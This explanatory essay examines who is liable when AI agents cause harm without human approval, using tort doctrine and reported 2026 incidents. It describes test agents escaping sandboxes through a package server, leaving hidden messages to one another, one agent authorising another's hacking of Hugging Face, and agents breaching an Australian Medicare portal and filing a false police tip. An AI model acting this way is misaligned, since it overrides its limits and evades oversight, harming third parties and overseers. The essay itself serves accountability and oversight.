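# Who is responsible when an AI agent causes harm and no human approved the action

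## The missing approver and how liability affects safety

Liability law determines who pays when one party harms another. It is awkward to apply to AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by taking actions over many steps, such as sending messages, running code or buying things. If a person has to approve each action before the agent carries it out, an investigator can start with what that person saw and whether they should have refused. Many businesses now run agents without this approval, and courts, legislatures and insurers are working out who should pay when such an agent does damage. Their answers affect safety as well as compensation, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them.

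### Agents and approvers

Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes agents as systems that achieve complex goals with limited direct supervision. Limited supervision covers a wide range. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, counts partly supervised systems as agents too, since a workable liability regime has to cover both these and fully autonomous systems. A human approver is a supervisor who must accept an individual action before the agent carries it out. Someone who reads a weekly summary of the agent's work, or who can switch it off, supervises the agent but does not approve its actions in advance.

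An AI agent can act without approval even when its designers meant to require it. In February 2025, OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs. The reporter, Geoffrey Fowler, had logged Operator into his grocery account, which gave it access to his payment details, but he had never authorised it to buy anything by itself. OpenAI had built in safeguards to stop Operator from doing anything irreversible without express permission. Haykel points out that the same failure might have allowed a much larger purchase.

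Businesses also give up human approval deliberately, most obviously for speed. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) imagines software agents paying one another a tenth of a cent for a single model query. Having a person check such a payment would cost far more than the payment itself, and the agents involved may exist for only seconds.

A high volume of actions has a similar effect, but more slowly. If an agent proposes 2,000 actions a day and a reviewer spends thirty seconds on each, the review takes almost seventeen hours. The business can hire more reviewers, slow the agent down or let the reviewer go faster, and the last is the easiest. Somebody who has clicked "accept" on several hundred harmless requests has little reason to read the next one closely. By then, approval still puts a name on the record but stops very few bad actions, and the business can save the reviewer's salary by removing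 the step.

The problem of the missing approver is older than language models. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, discussed a program that diagnosed lung cancer from microscope images in rural areas without an experienced pathologist. Requiring a human expert to confirm each diagnosis would have been impractical, because these areas needed the program for lack of such an expert. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes much the same point about current agents, noting that people delegate to them so they can stop reviewing every decision.

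### From the model to the victim

A wholesaler might use an agent to find suppliers and pay their invoices. A model developer trained the general-purpose model behind the agent. That company knows how the model behaved in testing and can retrain it, and it can withdraw the model unless it has published it for anyone to download and modify. But it does not know what the wholesaler sells or which bank account the agent can access. An agent builder then wraps the model in software that includes standing instructions, a memory, connections to email and payment systems, and a default list of actions that need confirmation. Often one company does both jobs, and the word "developer" covers either.

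The wholesaler is the deployer, the business or person who puts an agent to work and sets its task, tools and permissions. It cannot see inside the model, but it knows what a mistaken payment would cost, and it can cap payments at $500 or bring back a human approver for anything larger. The user is whoever types the instruction, perhaps a purchasing clerk, and controls little beyond the wording of the request. (Fowler was both user and deployer.) A third party is someone harmed who has no contract with the developer or the deployer, such as a company whose website crashes under the agent's repeated requests. Third parties have the least control. Herbosch contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous car, and could have taken another, with a hospital patient who does not know that AI plays any part in the treatment.

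Real deployments can be messier than this chain. Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder who accepts an app's offer to speed up the home internet connection. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of small open-source agents, which rely on an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. The open-source agents no longer exist, the surviving systems all report that they stayed within their instructions, and nobody recognises the agent that authorised the connection. A court cannot consider whether a person was careless until someone has traced the act to a person. Tracing may get harder as the number of agents grows. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, interviewed for Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for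 the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026), describes an agent distributing a single task across thousands of subagents.

### Why the agent itself cannot pay

An AI agent cannot be sued under current law because, according to *Operational Agency* (2026), AI is property, which bears no duties and therefore incurs no direct liability. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) found that AI systems count as objects everywhere that laws have ruled on the matter. They compare an AI system's position to that of a dog, whose owner pays if it bites someone. Even if an agent could be sued, a judgment against it would be worth little because, as Xu observes, agents cannot own assets, and a human intermediary holds the bank account or cryptographic keys behind every payment.

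Some scholars propose ways for AI agents, or companies run by them, to answer for harm themselves. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a literature review, reports a proposal for limited legal personhood, under which agents could make contracts and be responsible for their own conduct. Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company owned by humans and run by AI systems, which could hold property and be sued in its own name. Xu would let agents post their reputation scores as collateral, so that a default damages the score. The main objection is that such a defendant may have almost nothing with which to compensate victims. An A-corp's owners could withdraw its profits and leave too little to pay damages, and lowering an agent's reputation score does not compensate anyone. Arbel and colleagues reply that an A-corp would need money and computing power to pursue any goal, so the AI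 systems running it would try to avoid losing them in damages. They add that the human owners could still be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. The incentive to avoid damages works only if the A-corp has enough to lose. Alexander and colleagues are open to personhood for some future systems but would keep treating today's systems as legal objects.

### The responsibility gap

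Matthias concluded in 2004 that if the agent cannot answer for the harm, perhaps nobody can. He based this on the idea of control: people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and were able to choose differently. An ordinary machine's operating manual specifies what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it can predict the result, and therefore has control and is responsible. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible. In one of Matthias's examples, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible unless the candle exploded.

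Nobody can write a manual that fully specifies the behaviour of a machine that learns on the job. Matthias described an office lift system that adapts to traffic by trial and error, and one day leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that she misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since the sale. Trial-and-error learning involves making such errors, so debugging cannot remove them all. Matthias thought it unjust to blame people for behaviour they could not control, and unrealistic to give up the machines. This leaves a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person is justly responsible for it. Current agents also fit this description because their objectives, as Arbel and colleagues put it, emerge from training, instructions and accumulated memories that no human fully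 controls or observes.

The usual reply is that someone chose to build the machine or to put it to work. Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, give the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control of the car during the seizure, but knew one was possible, was able to weigh that risk, and decided to drive. On this view, people are responsible for a harm if they were causally involved, decided freely and knew the risk, even if they had no control at the moment of the accident. Wood (2024) argues similarly that behind almost every "autonomous" weapon there is a human who is plainly responsible for the decision to deploy it. An article on AIhub applies the argument to permissions, pointing out that when an agent deletes a company's live systems, it can do so because of permissions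 that a human defined.

Lauwaert and Oimann concede that a gap may remain where the consequences were unforeseeable, and negligence law has a similar limit. But the reply still looks right for most accidents. A firm that gives an agent a payment card knows that it may buy the wrong thing, even if nobody could have predicted the purchase of eggs. Matthias himself conceded much of the point in a footnote, where he allowed that a maker might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warning of the dangers.

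Matthias treated moral responsibility and legal liability together, but someone can be liable without being to blame. For example, the law can make a dog's owner pay for harm the dog causes without finding that the owner did anything wrong. Legislatures can therefore decide who pays for harm caused by an AI agent, even when no one is to blame for it.

Neither argument deals well with an agent that no longer has an owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that treating an AI as someone's property or ward fails when it has no identifiable human sponsor. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes to address this in advance by refusing to register an agent without a clear owner. If a registered agent later loses its owner, its authority to act would end when its digital credential expires.

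### What a victim has to prove

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, so the victim has to show what the defendant should have done but did not do. The victim does not have to show this under strict liability, which makes the defendant liable for harm regardless of how much care they took.

Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong committed by someone else, such as an employer's liability for an employee's wrong. Arbel and colleagues illustrate its limits with a 1995 California decision that a hospital was not vicariously liable for an employee's sexual assault, because the act fell outside the scope of employment. The rule also fits AI agents badly, because an agent owes no legal duties and so cannot commit a legal wrong for an employer to be liable for. Courts would have to extend the rule by analogy. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* describes a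 proposal by the legal scholar Anat Lior to do this, which would apply strict liability and allow an agent to have several principals at once, including the developer and the deployer.

Under all of these rules the victim must also prove causation, which means roughly that the harm would not have happened without the conduct or product in question and that the connection is not too remote. An American case about an absent attendant shows how much causation can matter. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* was moored in New York harbour with a cargo of flour. Its attendant, the bargee, had left at five in the afternoon and was still away twenty-one hours later. A tug's deckhand and a harbourmaster readjusted the mooring lines badly. Six barges drifted off, and a tanker's propeller tore a hole in the *Anna C*. Two tugs with pumps were close enough to save the barge, but nobody was aboard to notice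 the leak, and it sank.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand separated the collision damage from the sinking damage. The bargee's absence did not cause the collision, because the tug's men would have ignored any protest he made about the lines. It did cause the sinking, because he would have gone below, found the hole and called for help. The barge's owner could recover in full for the collision damage but had to bear a third of the sinking damage. The same reasoning applies to a missing approver, whose absence did not cause the harm if they would have clicked "accept" anyway.

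### How much care, and from whom

*Carroll Towing* is better known for the Hand formula, the test Hand used to decide whether the owner should have had someone aboard. Under it, a party that omits a precaution is negligent if the burden of the precaution (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). The formula does not require someone to be aboard at all times. Hand wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", and he held only that in a crowded wartime harbour the owner should have had a man aboard during working hours in daylight. By the same logic, a business needs a person to review an agent's action only when the expected loss exceeds the burden of review.

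Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it. Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, calls a precaution cost-justified if it costs less than the expected reduction in harm. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of causing a $100 million accident, and a $2 million precaution would cut the chance to 1%. The expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss, falls from $5 million to $1 million. The precaution is worth taking because it costs $2 million and reduces the expected loss by $4 million.

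A firm that can pay its debts will take the precaution under either rule. Under negligence, a firm that skips it faces $5 million in expected damages, while a firm that takes it spends $2 million and owes no damages because it was careful. Under strict liability, the careful firm still faces the remaining $1 million in expected damages, but its $3 million total is less than the $5 million it would face without the precaution.

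That last $1 million affects whether the firm should run the agent at all, but not how careful the firm is. Economists distinguish the activity level, which is how much of a risky activity someone does, from how carefully they do it. If the agent is worth $2.5 million to the firm before any of these costs, then under negligence the firm spends $2 million on the precaution, keeps $500,000 and deploys the agent, while its victims bear the remaining risk. Under strict liability the firm would lose $500,000, so it does not deploy. That is the better outcome, because the agent costs everyone together $3 million and yields $2.5 million. Strict liability can also deter too much. Where many of an agent's benefits go to people other than the firm, which Herbosch lists among the real difficulties with AI, a firm that pays for all the harm may abandon worthwhile projects.

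All of this assumes that the firm can pay. A judgment-proof defendant is one too poor to pay the damages it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that such a party treats any liability above its assets as if it were equal to its assets. A firm with $20 million cannot lose more than that, so it treats the $100 million accident as a $20 million one. The precaution lowers its expected payment from $1 million to $0.2 million. The precaution costs $2 million and saves the firm only $0.8 million, so the firm doesn't take it.

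| Rule and firm's assets | Expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with it | Cheaper for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, over $100 million | $5 million | $2 million | Take it |
| Strict liability, over $100 million | $5 million | $3 million | Take it |
| Negligence, $20 million | $1 million | $2 million | Skip it |
| Strict liability, $20 million | $1 million | $2.2 million | Skip it |

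Shavell proved that injurers need fewer assets to have an incentive to take proper care under negligence than under strict liability, because under negligence taking care frees them from liability altogether instead of only making it less likely. With these figures, the firm takes the precaution if it has at least $40 million in assets under negligence, or at least $50 million under strict liability. Below $40 million, it doesn't take the precaution under either rule. Firms that can't pay for all the harm they might cause also tend to engage in too many risky activities, as in Shavell's example of a utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

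These firms also can't be counted on to insure themselves. Someone with $30,000 who buys cover for a $100,000 liability spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victim. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, examined whether to allow only firms with enough assets into the activity or to make everyone insure. An asset requirement may exclude small firms that ought to take part, and compulsory insurance can weaken the incentive to be careful if the insurer cannot observe what the firm does.

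Hand's formula tests one party's care at a time, but an accident with an agent may involve four parties who could each have done something to prevent it. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and later a judge, argued that the loss should fall on the cheapest cost avoider, the party who could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. Pan, Swaroop and colleagues ask nearly the same question about AI in *AI Agents & Liability*: who is best able to prevent harms? The answer depends on the harm. If the wholesaler's agent empties the bank account because it had no spending limit, the wholesaler could have set one in a minute. If the model tends to work around restrictions in every business that uses it, retraining it once would cost the developer less than it would cost ten thousand deployers to each build their own safeguard.

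Companies in the chain can also shift the loss among themselves through an indemnity, a contractual promise to cover another party's losses or liability, so the company a court first holds liable may not be the one that finally pays. The third party has no such contract. The cheapest cost avoider may also be a start-up with $20 million. Even if a rule correctly makes it liable, it can't pay for losses beyond what it has, so it has too little reason to prevent them.

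The first question about any liability rule for agents is who pays and whether they have the money. The second is what the victim must prove and whether the defendant holds the evidence. The third is whether the rule gives each party reason to take more care, deploy fewer agents, or disclose what went wrong. Disclosure is the hardest of these to encourage through liability. A negligence claimant most needs a record showing that engineers knew about a fault, so firms have a reason to keep thin records. Under strict liability the engineers' knowledge matters less, but a firm still gains if nobody can connect the harm to its agent, and Arbel and colleagues expect both users and developers to prefer agents that are hard to trace. Haykel describes one possible bargain, immunity from liability in exchange for outside audits and disclosure, which would increase openness but leave victims without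 a claim.

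## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents entered other organisations' systems

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing acted on other organisations' computer systems without human approval. Agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Another agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The damage was modest in each case, but the incidents are fairly clear examples of harm that no human approved, because nobody had asked for anything like what the agents did.

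### Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software. In each task, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. These had no direct internet access but could install software packages from a server inside OpenAI. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company ran the test with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to find out the most the models could do. An unreleased research model took most of the actions that followed.

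No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may have had no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for answers elsewhere. They got onto the internet through the package server, which they also used to leave each other messages. From 10 July they got into Hugging Face using previously unknown security flaws and login credentials that people had carelessly exposed online. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. None of this improved their scores. Most of the agents already had the correct flag but carried on because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

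Hugging Face suffered most of the harm outside OpenAI. It detected and contained the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, and its staff linked the alarm to Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI told both Hugging Face and the public on 21 July, ten days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had also used four accounts on four other services, one of them to relay traffic and another to store data.

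OpenAI told the victim quickly, one day after making the connection, but it had missed earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the package server. The people who handled the crash didn't know what the other team's observations meant, so they rebuilt the server and let the tests resume.

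### The Medicare portal, June 2026

The Australian breach happened earlier but came to light later. On 18 June (the morning of 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending at OpenAI's request. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

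OpenAI told the agency that the model had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model opened patients' records or deleted anything. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also breached Victoria's health department and the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales.

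OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face incident prompted it to review billions of training and evaluation runs. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox where members of the public can report security problems. Staff first read it the next afternoon and confirmed on 15 September that the flaw was real. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard about the breach on 19 September, and he told the public on 23 September.

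The delay probably mattered more than the breach. The agent seems to have done little lasting damage, but the flaw it found was still there in September, so for almost three months anyone else who discovered it could have used it. A two-line warning in August would have let Services Australia start fixing it a month sooner. OpenAI said it wanted to finish investigating and give the government a full account, but it has since conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings.

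### The Philadelphia tip, July 2026

On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and then perform them. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude filled in the site's form to say it might have information about one of the murders.

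The tip was marked as spam, so it did little direct harm, but the police were still angry. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable and pointed out that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told them on 7 October. That was 81 days after the tip and two days before Anthropic published its own account.

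That account, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers a wider set of incidents, including cases where Claude worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Some involved federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

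### Where an approver might have stood

In all three incidents, the company that trained the model also deployed it, setting the task and giving the agent its tools. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could therefore blame a customer's settings or another company's model. The remaining questions are how careful a company must be when it lets an agent work unsupervised, and whether the victim has to prove carelessness at all.

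OpenAI could still argue that others share the blame. The package server came from another company and had a flaw that nobody knew about, and Hugging Face had flaws of its own. A court can reduce a victim's damages for the victim's own carelessness, much as Judge Hand made the owner of the *Anna C* bear a third of the loss from its sinking. But it would be harsh to call Hugging Face careless over flaws that nobody knew about.

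A person could not realistically have approved every action in the ExploitGym test, because there were too many and the point was to see what the models could do alone. OpenAI relied on the sandbox instead. The sensible role for a person was to respond to an alarm whenever an agent reached something outside it. One exchange between the agents shows why this was needed. An agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but paused after objecting in its written reasoning that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent, which had no authority to approve the action, then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

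In the Medicare case, the time to seek approval was when the agent couldn't get the data by ordinary means and started looking for another way in. OpenAI has since removed the need for that decision by giving its research agents stored copies of webpages instead of access to the live internet, so they have no government server to break into. Stored pages can be out of date or missing, but no reviewer has to monitor the agents.

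The Philadelphia tip is the easiest of the three cases. Pressing "submit" on a police form is a single, recognisable act, like OpenAI's Operator buying eggs, and Anthropic could have required a person's consent for it. Telling the model to stop before submitting would have been a weaker safeguard. Anderson describes another Anthropic case in which the model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping first. Anthropic has now suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

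### Hacking law and the problem of intent

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face, the obvious law to use would be the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American federal statute against hacking. Stan (2026) says in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that the law would be clear for a person, but that no one can yet say who is liable when an autonomous agent does the same thing.

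The Act is difficult to apply because its broadest offence requires that someone *intentionally* accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. Some of the Act's offences for damaging computers cover reckless or even accidental damage, but the access still has to be intentional. A victim can sue for compensation under the Act, usually after losing at least $5,000 in a year, but has to prove one of the same violations. Congress also ruled out suits under the Act over negligent software design.

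A company has no mind, so American courts usually look for an employee who had the required intent while doing their job, and attribute that intent to the company. There doesn't seem to be such an employee in the Hugging Face case. The engineers intended the models to attack only the test programs, which OpenAI was entitled to attack, and they built a sandbox to stop the models reaching anything else.

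The agents' reasoning looks much more incriminating. One agent noted that they were attacking a third party with a leaked credential, and added, "This is arguably unauthorized." If an employee had written that and carried on, a prosecutor would have had most of the evidence needed for a case. But an agent is not an employee or a legal person, and no settled rule lets a court treat its reasoning as the company's state of mind.

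A prosecutor might argue wilful blindness, the doctrine that someone who strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it counts as knowing it. The observations in late May would be the best evidence, but they look more like a failure to pass on a message than a decision to avoid finding out. Carelessness doesn't establish intent, and even recklessness about what the agents might do would not.

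Simply dropping the intent requirement would expose people whose software unintentionally enters someone else's system, such as the householder whose agents used a defence contractor's access point. Few people would want that householder prosecuted for hacking. But the requirement also protects a company that knows its models are good at breaking into systems and runs thousands of them.

Hacking law is even less useful against the Philadelphia tip, because anyone may fill in a public form. The wrong was the false statement. Pennsylvania makes it an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime, but only for someone who *knows* they have none, so the prosecutor would face the same problem.

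Australian law may make it easier to hold a company responsible. Sparke Helmore, a law firm, has examined how the country's criminal and privacy laws might apply to unauthorised access by an AI. Under the federal Criminal Code, the basic offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires someone to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. But the Code has an unusual rule that lets a prosecutor attribute intention to a company by proving that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. A prosecutor could then use weak safeguards and ignored warnings as evidence, without identifying a guilty employee. This argument is still a stretch, since tolerating weak safeguards isn't quite the same as tolerating hacking. TechCrunch reported on 24 September that Australia would investigate whether the breach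 had broken the law (cited in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026).

### Is negligence enough?

Some people think the gap in hacking law doesn't matter much, because victims can sue for negligence and the authorities can enforce consumer protection law, neither of which requires intent. American regulators took a similar position in 2023, when the Federal Trade Commission and three other agencies declared that existing laws apply to AI as they do to anything else.

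The Hugging Face incident supports this view surprisingly well, mostly because OpenAI has published so much of the evidence. Before the incident, OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents for signs of trouble, but it didn't run the monitors on these tests. It found afterwards that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It also built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that adding the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold.

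Under the Hand formula, a precaution that a company already owns and uses elsewhere is hard to call too burdensome. The finding about the monitors also helps to show causation, because a monitor, like the missing bargee on the *Anna C*, would have detected the problem in time. In OpenAI's defence, the monitoring system it tested is newer than the one it had in July and was improved with hindsight. Putting all of ChatGPT's safeguards around the model would also have defeated part of the purpose, which was to find out how dangerous the model could be without them. But that purpose doesn't excuse the lack of monitors, which could have watched the models without restricting them.

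Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, identified a gap in negligence law in his 2024 article *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. If a model does harm because nobody yet knows how to make such models reliably safe, the developer may have taken every reasonable precaution, and courts are reluctant to find that building or running the system was itself negligent. The victim then gets nothing, even though the developer chose to take the risk. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds that important gaps remain, especially for model developers.

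The gap Weil identifies in negligence law might not protect OpenAI from liability for the Hugging Face incident, because there were precautions it could have taken. The gap would matter more in a future incident where a developer ran every available monitor and still lost control of an agent. That developer would have a strong defence to a negligence claim, and such cases could become more common as agents become more capable.

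The bigger obstacle in practice may be that American courts generally don't let a stranger recover in negligence for purely financial loss, meaning loss without injury to a person or damage to property. Much of the cost of an intrusion like this is staff time, outside investigators and the replacement of credentials, so Hugging Face might prove that OpenAI was careless and still fail to recover most of its costs.

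Under consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a practice that causes consumers substantial injury, if they can't reasonably avoid the injury and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. The commission has used this power against companies with poor data security. But the victims here were a technology company and several public bodies, and they can't bring a case under that provision themselves. Existing law therefore looks adequate for showing that OpenAI fell short, but much less adequate for getting the victims compensated.

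OpenAI's posts on the Hugging Face incident mention help for Hugging Face but no payment. The help includes a place in a programme that gives security teams access to OpenAI's models for defence. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised Australia money for cyber defences and a local response task force. These may be worth more to Australia than damages for a small test file would have been, but OpenAI chose what to offer.

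### Why the companies disclosed

The companies had little legal reason to report the incidents quickly. Breach notification laws in American states and Australia generally put the duty to notify on the organisation that holds people's personal data, in these cases the victim. They place no such duty on a company whose agent broke in, and they don't apply if the agent took no personal data.

The speed of disclosure seems to have depended on whether the victim already knew. Hugging Face had found the intrusion, announced it and begun reconstructing it before OpenAI got in touch, so silence would have been risky as well as wrong. Services Australia did not know about its breach, and OpenAI did not email it until 29 days after recording the breach. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported that Australia's acting prime minister met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, earlier in September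 and that Altman did not mention the breach. Severity could also explain the difference, since the Hugging Face intrusion was far larger, and there are too few cases to separate the two explanations.

Concern for reputation was clearly one reason the companies disclosed what had happened. Fortune (2026) described heavy pressure on OpenAI from security researchers and executives to publish its side of the Hugging Face story. OpenAI did so on 26 August, after bringing in the security company CrowdStrike and letting two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the models' behaviour separately. OpenAI's disclosure of the incident also prompted Anthropic, a competitor, to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.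 This is probably the most encouraging part of the story, because Anthropic found the intrusions only by searching its own records and could have kept quiet about them.

Government pressure worked faster once it started. Albanese went public on 23 September, and within a week OpenAI had apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, and that Australia is seen as a key location for AI data centres. A company hoping to do business there has commercial reasons to apologise, apart from any legal ones.

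Fear of legislation is harder to show. The Australian government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans a dedicated AI safety law for 2027. OpenAI has offered to help develop practical approaches to disclosure, which is also a way to influence the rules. In the United States, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's July statement. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill was drafted before the disclosure, and that its reporting duty would not cover events during structured testing, which would probably exclude the Hugging Face incident.

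OpenAI made expensive repairs, pausing some training of its newest models and keeping its largest planned run on hold. It now requires monitoring of the models' reasoning in all tests where models of GPT-5.6 Sol's capability or above use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI had its own reasons to make these changes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, so better containment protects the company as much as anyone else. A developer whose agent harms only outsiders has no such reason, and outsiders who don't notice the harm depend on the developer to check its records and tell them.

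## Negligence law applied to autonomous acts: the English legal statement of 2026

A company whose agent breaks into someone else's server can argue in its defence that the agent caused the harm by itself, or that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. A panel of English lawyers expects the courts to reject the first argument in most cases, and California has banned it by statute. Companies can still make the second argument in both places, so liability depends largely on how much a careful company ought to foresee.

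### An opinion about existing law

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is a government-backed panel of judges, lawyers and academics that explains how English law applies to new technology. On 7 July 2026 it published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which covers unintended harm. The statement is not binding. But few AI cases have reached English judges, and Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

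The taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, the law firm HSF Kramer's summary of the January draft, explains that a system is autonomous if it can produce outputs that nobody determined or programmed in advance. People therefore find it hard to predict what the system will do, follow its reasoning or control its output. A defendant would normally offer these features as an excuse, but the taskforce treats them as defining features of AI, so a company can hardly claim to be surprised merely because its AI was unpredictable.

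The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies in the supply chain. Third parties have no contract and usually have to sue in negligence. They can't rely on vicarious liability, because an AI system can't commit a legal wrong. Patients are better placed than most third parties, since a hospital owes them a duty of care that it can't delegate. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the final statement adds that a hospital is likely to be liable for harm its AI does to a patient, even if the hospital was not negligent in using the AI.

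### Duty and breach

Everyone else must first show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. This is easy for some victims, such as a radiologist's patient, who is owed the same duty whether or not software helps to read the scan. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the software's developer may also owe the patient a duty if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, harmful and difficult for radiologists to spot.

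A negligence claim is much harder for someone who has lost only money. English law generally requires a special relationship in which the defendant took on responsibility towards the victim, and a business that has never heard of the agent's owner will rarely have one. Hugging Face would meet much the same obstacle in England as in America, however foreseeable the intrusion was.

The victim must then show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Courts would probably compare the defendant's testing and choice of model with industry guidance and expert evidence. If the system learned its behaviour, Mandagere (2026) expects courts to focus on its training data and on how the developer tested its outputs (*You could be liable for not using AI*). The taskforce thinks that a professional who fails to oversee an AI system's output is likely to be negligent, so a law firm or clinic takes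 a legal risk by removing its human approver. The taskforce also thinks a professional could be negligent for not using AI where a competent colleague would have used it.

### Proving that a precaution would have worked

The victim must also show that proper care would probably have prevented the harm, which is hard when nobody can tell why the agent acted as it did. The taskforce suggests experiments, such as running the system again with different inputs or guardrails.

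Suppose an agent breaks into other systems in 40 of every 100 test runs without a guardrail, and in 10 with it. The guardrail would have prevented about three-quarters of the break-ins, so it would probably have prevented the one that harmed the victim. But if it cuts the number only to 25, it prevents fewer than half, and the claim may fail even if the company was careless to leave the guardrail out. Judges are wary of deciding cases on statistics alone, but on this arithmetic, negligence seems to give companies a weak incentive to take precautions that remove less than half of a risk, unless a victim can show that the company should have combined several. OpenAI found that the software surrounding ChatGPT could cut compromises more than a hundredfold, which would easily meet the one-half threshold.

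English courts have some ways to help a victim who can't prove causation. If the defendant should have kept a record and didn't, the court can view the victim's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. A court did this in 2010 for an employee of a shipping company that had not measured noise levels. If several careless parties contributed to one harm, it may be enough to prove that each contributed materially. The taskforce also cites *Fairchild*, an asbestos case in which scientists could not determine which exposure had caused the disease. The House of Lords therefore accepted proof that an employer had materially increased the risk. Courts have not yet applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury.

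### Misuse and autonomous acts

A later event can break the chain of causation and relieve a careless party of liability, even if their carelessness contributed to the harm. The taskforce treats a criminal who misuses an AI system very differently from a system that does harm by itself.

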